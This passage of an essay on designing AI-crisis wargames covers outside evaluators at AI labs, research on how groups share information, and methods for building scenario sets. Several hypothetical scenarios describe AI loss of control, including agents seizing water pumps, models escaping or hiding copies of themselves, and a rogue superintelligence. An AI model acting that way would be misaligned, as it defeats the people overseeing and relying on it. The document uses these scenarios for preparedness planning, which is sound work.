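Anthropic's first choice did not meet the letter's conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the work itself. Accenture may do the job well, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading it. But Accenture could lose other business if it upset Anthropic, a risk the letter was meant to prevent. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

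OpenAI chose four research organisations in November, among them Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them good picks but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

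OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is fair for a first attempt, but the restriction on conversations is serious. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, so a company that chooses whom evaluators may talk to has some control over which blind spots they find.

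Such contacts had already caused some tension. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Employees who fear for their jobs will tell outsiders less, whichever account is correct.

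### Problems with using outsiders

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. A company may worry about exposing trade secrets, and a way past a model's safeguards could help criminals if it leaked. Organisers can reduce the risk by giving each guest only the information their question requires. A lawyer judging whether a mayor can requisition bottled water does not need a list of the pumps' weaknesses. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators also helps, because they can see sensitive material under stronger security controls. Secrecy can also be an excuse for withholding information, so the exercise's report should list what the outsiders asked for and did not get.

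Outside experts also lack the background that colleagues share. At the violet-teaming workshop, conversations sometimes wandered or stayed vague because everyone was partly outside their own subject. Batalis and colleagues suggest an introductory session or more thorough reading beforehand. Both take time from busy people, and a 20-minute introduction would use a sixth of a two-hour exercise, but that is better than having an expert spend the first hour working out what the system does.

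Outsiders who depend on their host for access and money may soften their conclusions, even without noticing. Many evaluators are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report who would pay for their work. The letter bans payments tied to findings, but an evaluator who wants another invitation still has a reason to be lenient. A fixed fee agreed in advance for several exercises, or payment by a third party, would be better. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. A host can partly address this by promising to answer each finding in writing.

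Outside experts may have interests of their own. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model can give red teamers an unfair advantage in their research or business. Outside experts should therefore declare what they stand to gain. Red teamers may also have to read disturbing material for hours, so they need fair pay, a clear warning and access to psychological support.

Famous guests can cause a different problem. Downes-Martin warned that players try to please their bosses, and they may well do the same with a famous scientist. The scientist may also know no more than anyone else about most of the scenario. For example, someone who won a prize for work on neural networks may not know how to repair a pump. Organisers can introduce guests by the question they have come to answer, without listing their honours. The facilitator can also ask everyone to write down an answer before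 the famous guest speaks.

### From finding a gap to recording what changed

To find out which experts are missing, the organiser can write down what the current plan assumes and ask who on the staff could tell if each assumption were false. The water company's list might look like this:

| The plan assumes that | Who on the staff can check it | Whom to invite |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can run the pumps by hand for three days | The shift supervisor, who has done it | Nobody |
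| The mayor can requisition bottled water from supermarkets | Nobody | A lawyer who works on emergency powers |
| The agents cannot get people to help them | Nobody | A fraud investigator |
| New controllers could arrive and be working overnight | A buyer who has read the supplier's brochure | An engineer who has replaced controllers in an emergency |
| The control system was secure before the attack | The manager who chose it | A security auditor with no ties to the company or the supplier |

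The list will miss assumptions that nobody on the staff has noticed, so one outsider should read the plan and add to the list before the organiser sends the other invitations.

How the organiser should choose a guest depends on what the exercise lacks. If it lacks knowledge, the organiser can send candidates one option from the plan and ask for half a page on what is wrong with it. The organiser will usually learn more from this than from a CV. If it lacks practical knowledge, it helps to ask candidates when they last did the job themselves. If it lacks independence, the organiser needs to ask candidates about money, shares, past employers and hopes of future work. Where experts disagree strongly, as they do about the chance of an AI catastrophe, one guest cannot represent the field, so the organiser should invite at least two who disagree.

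A few days before the exercise, each guest should receive a short briefing that explains what the system does, what safeguards it has, what the organisation has the power to do and which question the guest is there to answer. The briefing should leave out the options the staff prefer, because guests may otherwise spend their time improving those. At the start of the exercise, each guest can take two minutes to tell the staff the fact about their field that newcomers most often get wrong.

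To record how the guests affect the staff's options, the notetaker needs a list of those options from before the guests spoke. The staff could work alone for the first half hour and hand in their list before the guests join them. The notetaker then records every option that somebody adds, revises or drops, and whose remark led to the change. The scores below use the earlier plausibility scale, from 1 (impossible in the time available) to 4 (everything already in place).

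| Before | What the guest said | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor requisitions bottled water | Lawyer: the mayor has no such power, but the city has an emergency contract to buy it | The city buys the water under its contract | 1 | 4 |
| (no option) | Fraud investigator: the agents could hire guards through job websites | The police ask the websites to remove the adverts | – | 3 |
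| The supplier sends new controllers overnight | Engineer: nobody keeps them in stock, and they take months to build | (dropped) | 1 | – |

Independent raters should score both versions of each option without knowing which came first. Here the guests added two usable options and removed one that would have failed. The removal matters as much as the additions, because the company might have spent the first night of a real emergency waiting for the controllers.

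A group may also improve its list because it has more time. If the organiser runs several groups, some of them should spend the second part of the exercise without guests, for comparison. Someone should also show each dropped option to a second expert. If the engineer was wrong about the controllers, the company has lost a good option, and nobody in the room is likely to notice.

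## Getting a mixed group to share what its members know

Even a well-chosen group can produce a narrow list of options, because people in a discussion mostly talk about what they all already know. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, usually by asking students or online volunteers to choose between options that the researchers wrote. Players in an exercise on AI also have to invent the options, and no one knows the right answer, so the results may not fully apply. They still suggest some easy changes to how a session runs.

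### A better option that nobody can see

Suppose AI agents have seized a city's water pumps, and four people must choose between restoring the pumps' controllers from a backup and running the pumps by hand. All four know three facts that favour restoring the controllers: the backup is recent, the staff practised the procedure last month, and the restoration would bring every pump back by morning. Each also knows one fact that favours running the pumps by hand.

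| Player | Facts for restoring the controllers | Fact for running the pumps by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Control engineer | The same three | The pumps still have working hand controls |
| Emergency manager | The same three | Forty retired operators would come in to help |
| Hospital manager | The same three | Hospitals have stored enough water to cope with low pressure |
| Specialist in AI agents | The same three | The agents could seize restored controllers again, but not pumps cut off from the network |
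| All four together | 3 facts | 4 facts |

If every fact counts equally, each player sees three reasons to restore the controllers and one reason not to. Together they have four reasons to run the pumps by hand, which is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group's combined information shows which option is best, but each member's share of it favours another.

The group will probably miss the better option even if everyone is honest and helpful. Suppose each player has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know goes unmentioned only if all four leave it out, so it comes up 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), compared with 50% for a fact that only one player knows. On average, the group hears 2.8 facts for restoring the controllers and 2 for running the pumps by hand. All four facts for the better option come up only 6% of the time. Even if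 each player had an 80% chance of mentioning a fact, all four facts would come up only 41% of the time.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed this explanation and added that people prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour. They tested it by asking groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each member saw only two of A's good points, 18% of 38 groups chose A. These groups still had all the information between them, and the researchers had warned members that their descriptions might differ.

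Discussion made matters slightly worse, raising the share of members who preferred candidate B from 61% to 75% in the groups whose information favoured B. All seven groups that chose A despite the split information happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start. This supports the earlier advice to invite several supporters of each view about AI.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with split information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed groups, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the meta-analysis. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one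 member knew (r = 0.56) and when they spent a larger share of the discussion on those facts (r = 0.25). Both correlations are larger than any reported earlier between team diversity and performance, though researchers design hidden profiles so that sharing matters a lot.

Greater motivation does not seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

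### Hearing a fact and using it

A facilitator can get people to say more, but the group may ignore what they say. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 online groups of five choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups got no help, some got a one-time reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o, an older language model.

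| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added at least one new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups helped by the language model mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, a moderate to large effect (d = 0.61). The reminder and the human facilitator made no significant difference to the number of facts mentioned. None of the three improved the groups' decisions. In every condition, at least a third of the groups whose mentioned facts favored the best city must have chosen another.

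The model may have done better than the human facilitators because it addressed individuals by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans. It often directed questions to people who had said nothing. A human facilitator can easily do the same, but will need another method to get the group to use the answers.

People seem to judge new facts by whether they fit a choice they have already made. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals the written record of a discussion that covered every fact, yet hardly anyone found the best option.

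One promising remedy is for members to exchange facts before they state preferences. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that did so found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. Groups rarely exchange facts first on their own. Nicholson and colleagues studied transcripts of 17 student groups and found that 14 had opened by asking each member which candidate they had picked. Exchanging facts first takes a few minutes, during which the facilitator has to interrupt anyone who starts recommending things.

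Telling the group who knows what also helps. It improved both sharing and decisions in another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite. Their own participants did not know they had received different information, and some pretended to recognise facts that only a colleague had seen. A lawyer might similarly pretend to understand when an engineer mentions a "failover controller", and the rest of the group may conclude that the matter needs no explanation.

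Another disadvantage of a mixed group is that its members have often never met. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the clues were split among the members. An organiser could therefore introduce the outside experts to some of the staff a few days before the exercise.

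### Losing ideas while waiting to speak

Only one person can speak at a time. If twelve players share a 30-minute discussion equally, each speaks for two and a half minutes and spends the remaining time waiting. While waiting, people forget ideas, drop ones that no longer seem to fit the conversation, or rehearse one idea instead of thinking of another. Psychologists call this production blocking.

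In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe compared groups that talked with the same number of people working alone, whose lists they then combined. The people working alone produced more ideas. People in separate rooms also produced fewer ideas when they had to wait for one another to finish speaking, which suggests that the waiting itself is an important cause of the groups' lower output.

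The obvious remedy is to have players write down options alone before anyone speaks. This mainly increases the number of options, but it may also improve sharing. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of earlier research, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. Writing alone takes some minutes of silence and gives the analyst more duplicates to merge. Players may also become attached to what they wrote. To reduce that risk, the organiser should ask for several options and the facts behind them, without asking anyone to pick a favourite yet.

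Splitting the players into two parallel groups doubles each person's speaking time and prevents one early suggestion from dominating both lists. However, it can also separate facts that players need to combine. If the four players in the water-pump example split into two pairs, each pair would have three facts for restoring the controllers and only two for running the pumps by hand, so both pairs would probably choose the worse option. The players should exchange facts in one room before they split up.

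Making one group bigger is a poor substitute. In *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, Tausczik and Huang studied online discussions with up to 32 people and found that medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

A devil's advocate is someone the organiser tells to argue against the group's preferred option. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared this method with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which devil's advocacy also improved decisions but caused more personal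 friction.

Assigning people positions to argue does not always improve a group's decision. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues told each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate. The groups discussed more of the facts that only one member knew, but Nicholson and colleagues note that their decisions were no better. Perhaps people discount an argument when they know that the speaker was told to make it.

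Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than an assigned one. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members initially disagreed made better decisions, mainly because they discussed the options more intensely. Having one dissenter helped about as much as having every member disagree. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit when members disagreed about which of two inferior candidates to choose, but they had only 17 such groups.

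An organiser can often find sincere disagreement, which can't be ordered, in the lists that players write alone. If eleven people want to restore the controllers and the AI specialist has written that the agents would seize them again, the facilitator should ask the specialist to explain. When the lists show no disagreement, it is still worth assigning someone to argue the other side.

Another common technique is the premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. Nicholson and colleagues tried a version with 56 groups of students who had just chosen a university president. Of the 25 groups that had chosen badly, 11 switched to the best candidate. But of the 31 that had chosen well, 18 switched to a worse one, so the number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. Nicholson and colleagues report an overall benefit from this study and a second one with a control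 group, but the switches in both directions show that a premortem can also turn a group against a good choice. The groups had imagined the failure of only one candidate, which may have made the others look better than they were. In an exercise, players should run a premortem on at least two options before comparing them.

An easier safeguard is for the group to agree in advance that if it is about to settle on an option, it will first review the advantages of the options it is rejecting. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, groups with such an "if-then" plan did better than groups that had only resolved to review those advantages.

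### Rank and anonymity

The case for letting junior people speak first rests mostly on inference. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, and 28% when they did. The other members had no power over them, so a boss's opinion would probably do at least as much harm. Senior people may also deserve less deference than they get. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) argues that years of managing erode a person's specialist knowledge, while past success makes them overconfident about events they can't control.

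Having players speak in order of rank, from most junior to most senior, should bring out more facts from junior players. It takes little time, but it can annoy senior players and embarrass a nervous junior. The facilitator can explain the order beforehand, when asking senior players to agree to the rest of the procedure.

Anonymous written options go further, because a pump operator can criticise the manager's plan without signing the criticism. This should help people raise options that are embarrassing or that blame someone in the room. But anonymity also hides whether the person making a claim has the expertise to support it, which the group needs to know. It is also weak protection in a mixed group, since everyone will guess who wrote the note about emergency powers. A reasonable compromise is to display options without names but have people state facts openly and say how they know them.

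### A plan for two hours

The plan below uses the twelve-player roster described earlier, with eleven players on the emergency committee and a researcher playing the agents.

| Minutes | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator describes the crisis, introduces each player by what they know, and warns that nobody has all the facts | Players know whom to ask |
| 10–20 | Everyone on the committee writes alone: at least three options, and two facts that the others may not know. The notetaker collects copies | Nobody has to wait, and the notetaker gets a record from before the discussion |
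| 20–40 | Each committee member has 90 seconds to state facts, most junior first. The facilitator stops anyone who recommends an option, and writes the facts where all can see them | The group hears the facts before it forms a preference |
| 40–60 | Two mixed groups, of five and six, develop options in separate rooms, using the written lists without names | People speak more, and one idea cannot dominate both groups |
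| 60–70 | The groups compare lists and merge duplicates, while the researcher plans the agents' response | The overlap gives a rough idea of what both groups missed |
| 70–80 | The researcher announces what the agents do next, and the facilitator rules on whether they could | The committee has to reconsider its options |
| 80–100 | The facilitator asks real doubters to object to the leading options. The players revise those options, then review the advantages of the ones they are about to reject | Facts that somebody mentioned earlier get a second chance |
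| 100–110 | Everyone privately writes down their preferred option and their main remaining doubt | The notetaker can see disagreement that nobody voiced |
| 110–120 | The committee agrees on its advice, and each player names one fact that changed their mind | The notetaker can trace which information mattered |

Nobody has tested this combination, and it leaves only about 40 minutes for open debate. An organiser who wants more time could collect the written lists the day before, though some busy people will not send them.

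The period for objections comes from matrix games, wargames in which players argue about whether a move would work. In *Conflicts in Wargames*, published by War on the Rocks, the retired US Army strategist Thomas Nagle recommends it for other wargames too, because people challenge claims more readily when objecting is part of the rules. He also wants the control team to record disputes that the players could not settle, since these show what needs further research. Nagle created a platform for online matrix games, so he has a stake in the format, but his advice is sensible. He warns that short games make players more dependent on how someone first framed the problem. One British group avoided this by running a game over six weeks, which gave its 60 participants time to research each move.

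### Signs that sharing failed

The notetaker should compare the lists from minute 20 with the final advice. In the Stasser and Titus experiment, 47 groups began with a single leading candidate, and 43 of them chose that candidate. If the committee's final advice is the same option most players wrote down at the start, unchanged, the discussion may have added little. Early agreement can also mean the answer was obvious, so the notetaker should check whether anyone wrote down a fact that counted against it.

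The record should also show how many of the privately written facts the players mentioned. If the eleven players wrote 22 facts and mentioned 8, the group used about a third of the special knowledge its members were invited to contribute. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much it discussed facts that single members knew, not on how much it discussed facts everyone knew. The notetaker should also mark whether anyone responded to each fact, because the groups that Nicholson and colleagues recorded sometimes mentioned a crucial fact, even repeatedly, and carried on as before.

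If ten of twelve final options concern the control system, the engineers probably dominated the discussion, even if the hospital manager spoke often. If no option changed after minute 80, either the objections were weak or nobody listened to them.

Players' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a group has chosen. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, about three-quarters of the groups chose an inferior city, yet on average their members thought they had done well and found the discussion productive.

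If these signs appear, the analyst can still recover some of what the group missed from the written lists, which may contain good options that nobody mentioned aloud. Those options belong in the results, labelled as undiscussed, and the raters can score them with the rest.

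## Choosing a range of scenarios

Even a well-chosen group that shares everything it knows will mostly respond to the scenario it is given. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues report, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the cyberattack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If AI agents were acting by themselves, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly do while mobilising against it.

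Because the players didn't know who was responsible, they could pick out "no-regret" measures that they would want regardless of who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A single scenario with one known culprit can't show which measures these are. If RAND had named China at the start, the players would probably have listed ways to confront China, and nobody would have noticed how much the list depended on one sentence in the briefing.

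### Building a set of nine

To build a set of scenarios, an organiser can list the factors that would change what people could do, give each factor a few levels, remove combinations that could not happen, and choose scenarios that differ as much as possible. Take these four factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misuse: somebody uses AI to do harm | Accident: AI or its users make a mistake | Loss of control: AI acts against its users' instructions |
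| Leading actor (who is using the AI) | Government | Company | Criminals |
| Speed of the harm | Hours | Weeks | Years |
| Availability of the model | Only its developer can run it | Customers pay to use it online | Anyone can download it |

Four factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, far more than most organisers can run. It is much easier to cover every *pair* of levels from different factors, such as an accident that takes hours. There are 54 such pairs, nine for each of the six pairs of factors. Each scenario contains six of them, so covering all 54 takes at least nine scenarios. The nine below cover each pair exactly once.

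| | Cause | Actor | Speed | Availability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse | Government | Hours | Developer only | A government uses a secret model to shut down a rival's power grid overnight |
| 2 | Misuse | Company | Weeks | Download | A trading firm uses a free model to rig electricity prices |
| 3 | Misuse | Criminals | Years | Paid service | Fraudsters with ordinary paid accounts slowly destroy trust in online banking |
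| 4 | Accident | Government | Weeks | Paid service | A welfare agency's AI wrongly stops payments to a million people |
| 5 | Accident | Company | Years | Developer only | An AI company's unreleased model puts the same security flaw into years of software |
| 6 | Accident | Criminals | Hours | Download | Extortionists aim at one hospital and disable hundreds by mistake |
| 7 | Loss of control | Government | Years | Download | Agents built from a free model gradually stop obeying the officials who use them |
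| 8 | Loss of control | Company | Hours | Paid service | Agents that a water company rents seize its pumps |
| 9 | Loss of control | Criminals | Weeks | Developer only | A gang develops its own advanced model, which escapes |

Such a table starts with every combination of the first two factors. The level of the third factor is the remainder when the sum of the first two level numbers is divided by 3. The level of the fourth is the remainder when the first number plus twice the second is divided by 3. In scenario 8, for example, the cause is level 2 and the actor is level 1. The sum for speed is 3, which leaves remainder 0 (hours), and the sum for availability is 4, which leaves remainder 1 (paid service). Software testers use the same idea, called pairwise testing, to find faults that appear only when two settings coincide. Nine scenarios picked at random from the 81 would cover only about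 36 pairs on average.

Scenario 9 is a problem because a gang is very unlikely to have the money and computers to develop an advanced model. If it stole one, the developer would no longer be the only one able to run it. The organiser could rule out criminals with a developer-only model, but deleting scenario 9 would also lose five possible pairs, such as loss of control of a developer-only model. Giving the gang a downloaded model instead recovers three of the five. The other two need a new scenario, such as one in which an AI company's unreleased model spends weeks hiding copies of itself on the company's computers. The resulting ten scenarios cover all 53 remaining pairs, and no set of nine could.

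A list that covers every pair of levels still leaves out most combinations of three. None of these scenarios has criminals deliberately misusing a model that anyone can download, which many people would consider the most obvious danger. The organiser should therefore read through the list and add any important scenarios that are missing.

### The Canadian set and RAND's set

Real sets of scenarios usually cover only part of the possible range, often on purpose. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a one-day workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 by CIGI, a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The scenarios combined three factors: how capable AI is in 2030 (five levels), whether people can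 control it (two levels), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, two or one). The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Under control? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Hardly better than in 2025 | Yes | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | Much better, but not yet AGI | Mostly | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
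| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences | Yes | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence | Yes | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences | No | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone building one |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme scenarios because they are harder to handle and usually neglected. They left out artificial general intelligence because they expected it to turn almost immediately into superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, although they think control is highly unlikely. This is a good reason to keep an unlikely scenario, since players may otherwise never examine a plan that powerful people already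 have.

They also left out weaker AI that nobody can control, partly because less capable AI seems easier to control. The only uncontrolled AI in the set is therefore a superintelligence, so participants who found that scenario hopeless could not tell how much of the difficulty came from the lack of control and how much from the superintelligence. Robot Insurgency fills this gap, since its agents escape in a world otherwise much like the present. The five scenarios cover fewer than half of the 31 possible pairs of levels. CFG, a European think tank, used only two factors for its own five main scenarios.

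RAND seems to have chosen its scenarios by subject, without a grid. Girven described the first nine only in general terms, from economic disruption to rogue agents, but RAND has since named ten scenarios in its publications. The table describes the seven with the clearest public accounts and includes one response that players discussed in each.

| Scenario | Crisis | One response |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | Shut down selected machines |
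| Two Moonshots | China and an American company race to AGI | Relax energy rules for AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic | Build better early-warning systems for disease |
| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese AI system closes the security holes that American spies used, and cyberattacks follow | Sabotage the system |
| Societal Warfare | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Investigate attacks jointly with allies |
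| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | AI disrupts jobs, tax revenue and public trust | Prepare emergency payments that start when job losses pass a threshold |

The account of Cyber Surprise comes from *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about six sessions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26. The other three scenarios (European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control) appear in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which also covers 26 games, including some about business and civil society.

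RAND's scenarios cover more varied subjects than the Canadian ones, which all concern how far AI develops and who controls it. They include an accident, deliberate attacks, a loss of control and a slump in employment. The actors vary less, and China is the rival, the suspect or the attacker in at least four of the ten scenarios. RAND has since widened the set. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, also from RAND, covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios.

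The responses in the table differ a lot, but players in most of these scenarios wanted governments to be able to judge for themselves what an AI system can do. In Two Moonshots they needed this to check an American company's claim to have built AGI. In Robot Insurgency they needed it to study the agents, and in the economic games they did not want to rely on what AI companies reported. A request that comes up in so many different crises is probably worth acting on. However, RAND's notetakers look for missing capabilities in every game, which may make such requests more likely to appear in its reports.

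### When a different scenario changes the options

A change of scenario can leave players with the same options as before, so the organiser should choose changes that remove options or create new ones. Shamir and colleagues used such a change in their exercises with European officials. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Officials were reluctant to act against a national champion because that would mean admitting their own failure, but they had some leverage over the developer.

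In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable "open-weight" model, meaning anyone could download and run it, with few safety constraints. Putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop criminals, because they could use the other model. Protecting vulnerable systems, warning the organisations most at risk and sharing intelligence with allies would still help. The main change on the grid above was in the availability of the model, and it showed which options depend on a cooperative developer.

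The comparison was not controlled, because the open-weight model always came second. By then officials had been discussing the crisis for some time, so some of their later ideas may have come from having longer to think. An organiser could check this by starting half the sessions with the open-weight model.

A randomised experiment found a much smaller effect. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised "Green State", whose ally was in a dispute with "Purple State", a rival nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both groups received the same briefing, except that only one was told how far Purple State used AI in its national security.

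In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were on average. Purple State then attacked the ally and later Green State, whatever the players did. The groups still did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple State's military network they wanted to hit or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS concluded that varying levels of AI had "no observable effect on strategy".

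That conclusion is too broad. The experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but not how strong it was. It also found one significant difference, in the third round, when players who didn't know about Purple State's AI chose a more aggressive conventional attack, arguing that they had to escalate to end the crisis. By the earlier formula, 29 players give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in averages only if it is about one standard deviation or more, which is large. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so the true chance was lower. Because the menu of responses was fixed, nobody could suggest a new kind, even if the uncertainty had inspired one.

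Still, the result is believable for the first round. Green State could send diplomats, impose sanctions or move ships whether or not it understood Purple State's AI. In the European exercises, by contrast, the new model made one of the government's main tools much less useful. Before using a factor, the organiser should therefore write down, for each change of level, at least one option it would rule out or make possible. If there isn't one, varying the factor probably wastes sessions.

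Speed passes this test easily, since a parliament can pass a law in a year but not overnight. Predd and colleagues saw that advice in Two Moonshots depended on how much time the players thought they had. RAND is also studying this in Breakwater, a game about sabotage and attacks between rivals in the AI race. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) includes the question of how beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks players will take.

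### How much detail to give

The organisers of the violet-teaming workshop on disease surveillance noticed that open scenarios slowed their groups down but also produced the most novel ideas. They had no comparison to test this, but both effects are plausible, because a group with an open scenario has to work out what is happening before it can respond, and different people will fill the gaps differently.

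The European officials experienced the first effect. They had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, and Shamir and colleagues report that they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. In Robot Insurgency, however, the missing culprit was useful because it made players consider several crises in one session. Organisers of a cyber exercise, writing in The Cipher Brief, also recommend enough ambiguity for a good debate.

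Details are most useful when they help players judge how large a response should be. CSIS told its players that 20 missiles had got through, damaging a frigate and killing up to 20 soldiers of the allied state and four of Green State's advisers. Without those numbers, players would have argued about whether the attack was serious. Details do more harm when they suggest the answer. If the briefing on the water pumps mentions that the city owns forty tanker trucks, most groups will send them out.

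Detail can also make a scenario seem more probable than it is. *AI 2027* is a very detailed story that tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. This makes it easier to check and argue with, but it is presented as "one of many possible futures" and has two different endings. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. Players should hear this before they start, so that they don't plan for one exact version of events.

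A good compromise for a two-hour exercise is a one-page briefing on what has happened, who has been hurt and what still works. It should leave open whatever people would be unsure about in reality, such as who is responsible or what the agents want. The facilitator can keep a second page of facts to give out only when someone asks. If a player asks how long the reservoirs will last, for example, the facilitator reads out the answer, and the notetaker records that the group thought of the question.

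### Scenarios written by the public

All these methods depend on the designers listing the right factors, and designers who work in the same field may well leave out the same ones. One remedy is to ask members of the public to write scenarios, an approach that Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos examined in 2026. People who would live through a crisis may think of consequences that a security analyst wouldn't. Someone who depends on home care, for example, might write about an AI scheduling system that quietly drops visits to the patients who complain least. Such a story would suggest a fifth factor, namely who suffers first and whether anybody notices.

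Adding a fifth factor with three levels requires few extra scenarios. It raises the number of combinations from 81 to 243, but eleven scenarios are enough to cover every pair of levels.

Stories from the public have weaknesses too. Many people will borrow from films or last week's news, and few can judge whether a model could do what they describe. Open invitations also attract people who already care about the subject. *AI 2027* asked readers to challenge its story and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives, but people who finish a long AI forecast are rarely typical of the public. An organiser who wants a wider range of ideas should recruit and pay writers from groups the system would affect.

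The organiser can then sort the stories by the factors in the grid. Stories that fit a combination in the grid can supply realistic details. Those that fit nowhere are more valuable, because they may reveal a missing factor. A technical expert should check them before anyone plays them, and try to repair an implausible story before rejecting it. For example, if a home-care system couldn't hide its errors on purpose, it might still hide them by accident, and the players would face much the same crisis.

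### More scenarios or more runs

An organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between adding scenarios and repeating existing ones. Suppose that each scenario could lead to 30 options and that each group playing it lists 40% of them, or 12. A second group playing the same scenario will also list 12 options, but on average 40% of those will be repeats. The table shows how many new options to expect from the next session.

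| Next session | New options |
|---|---|
| Second run of the same scenario | 7.2 |
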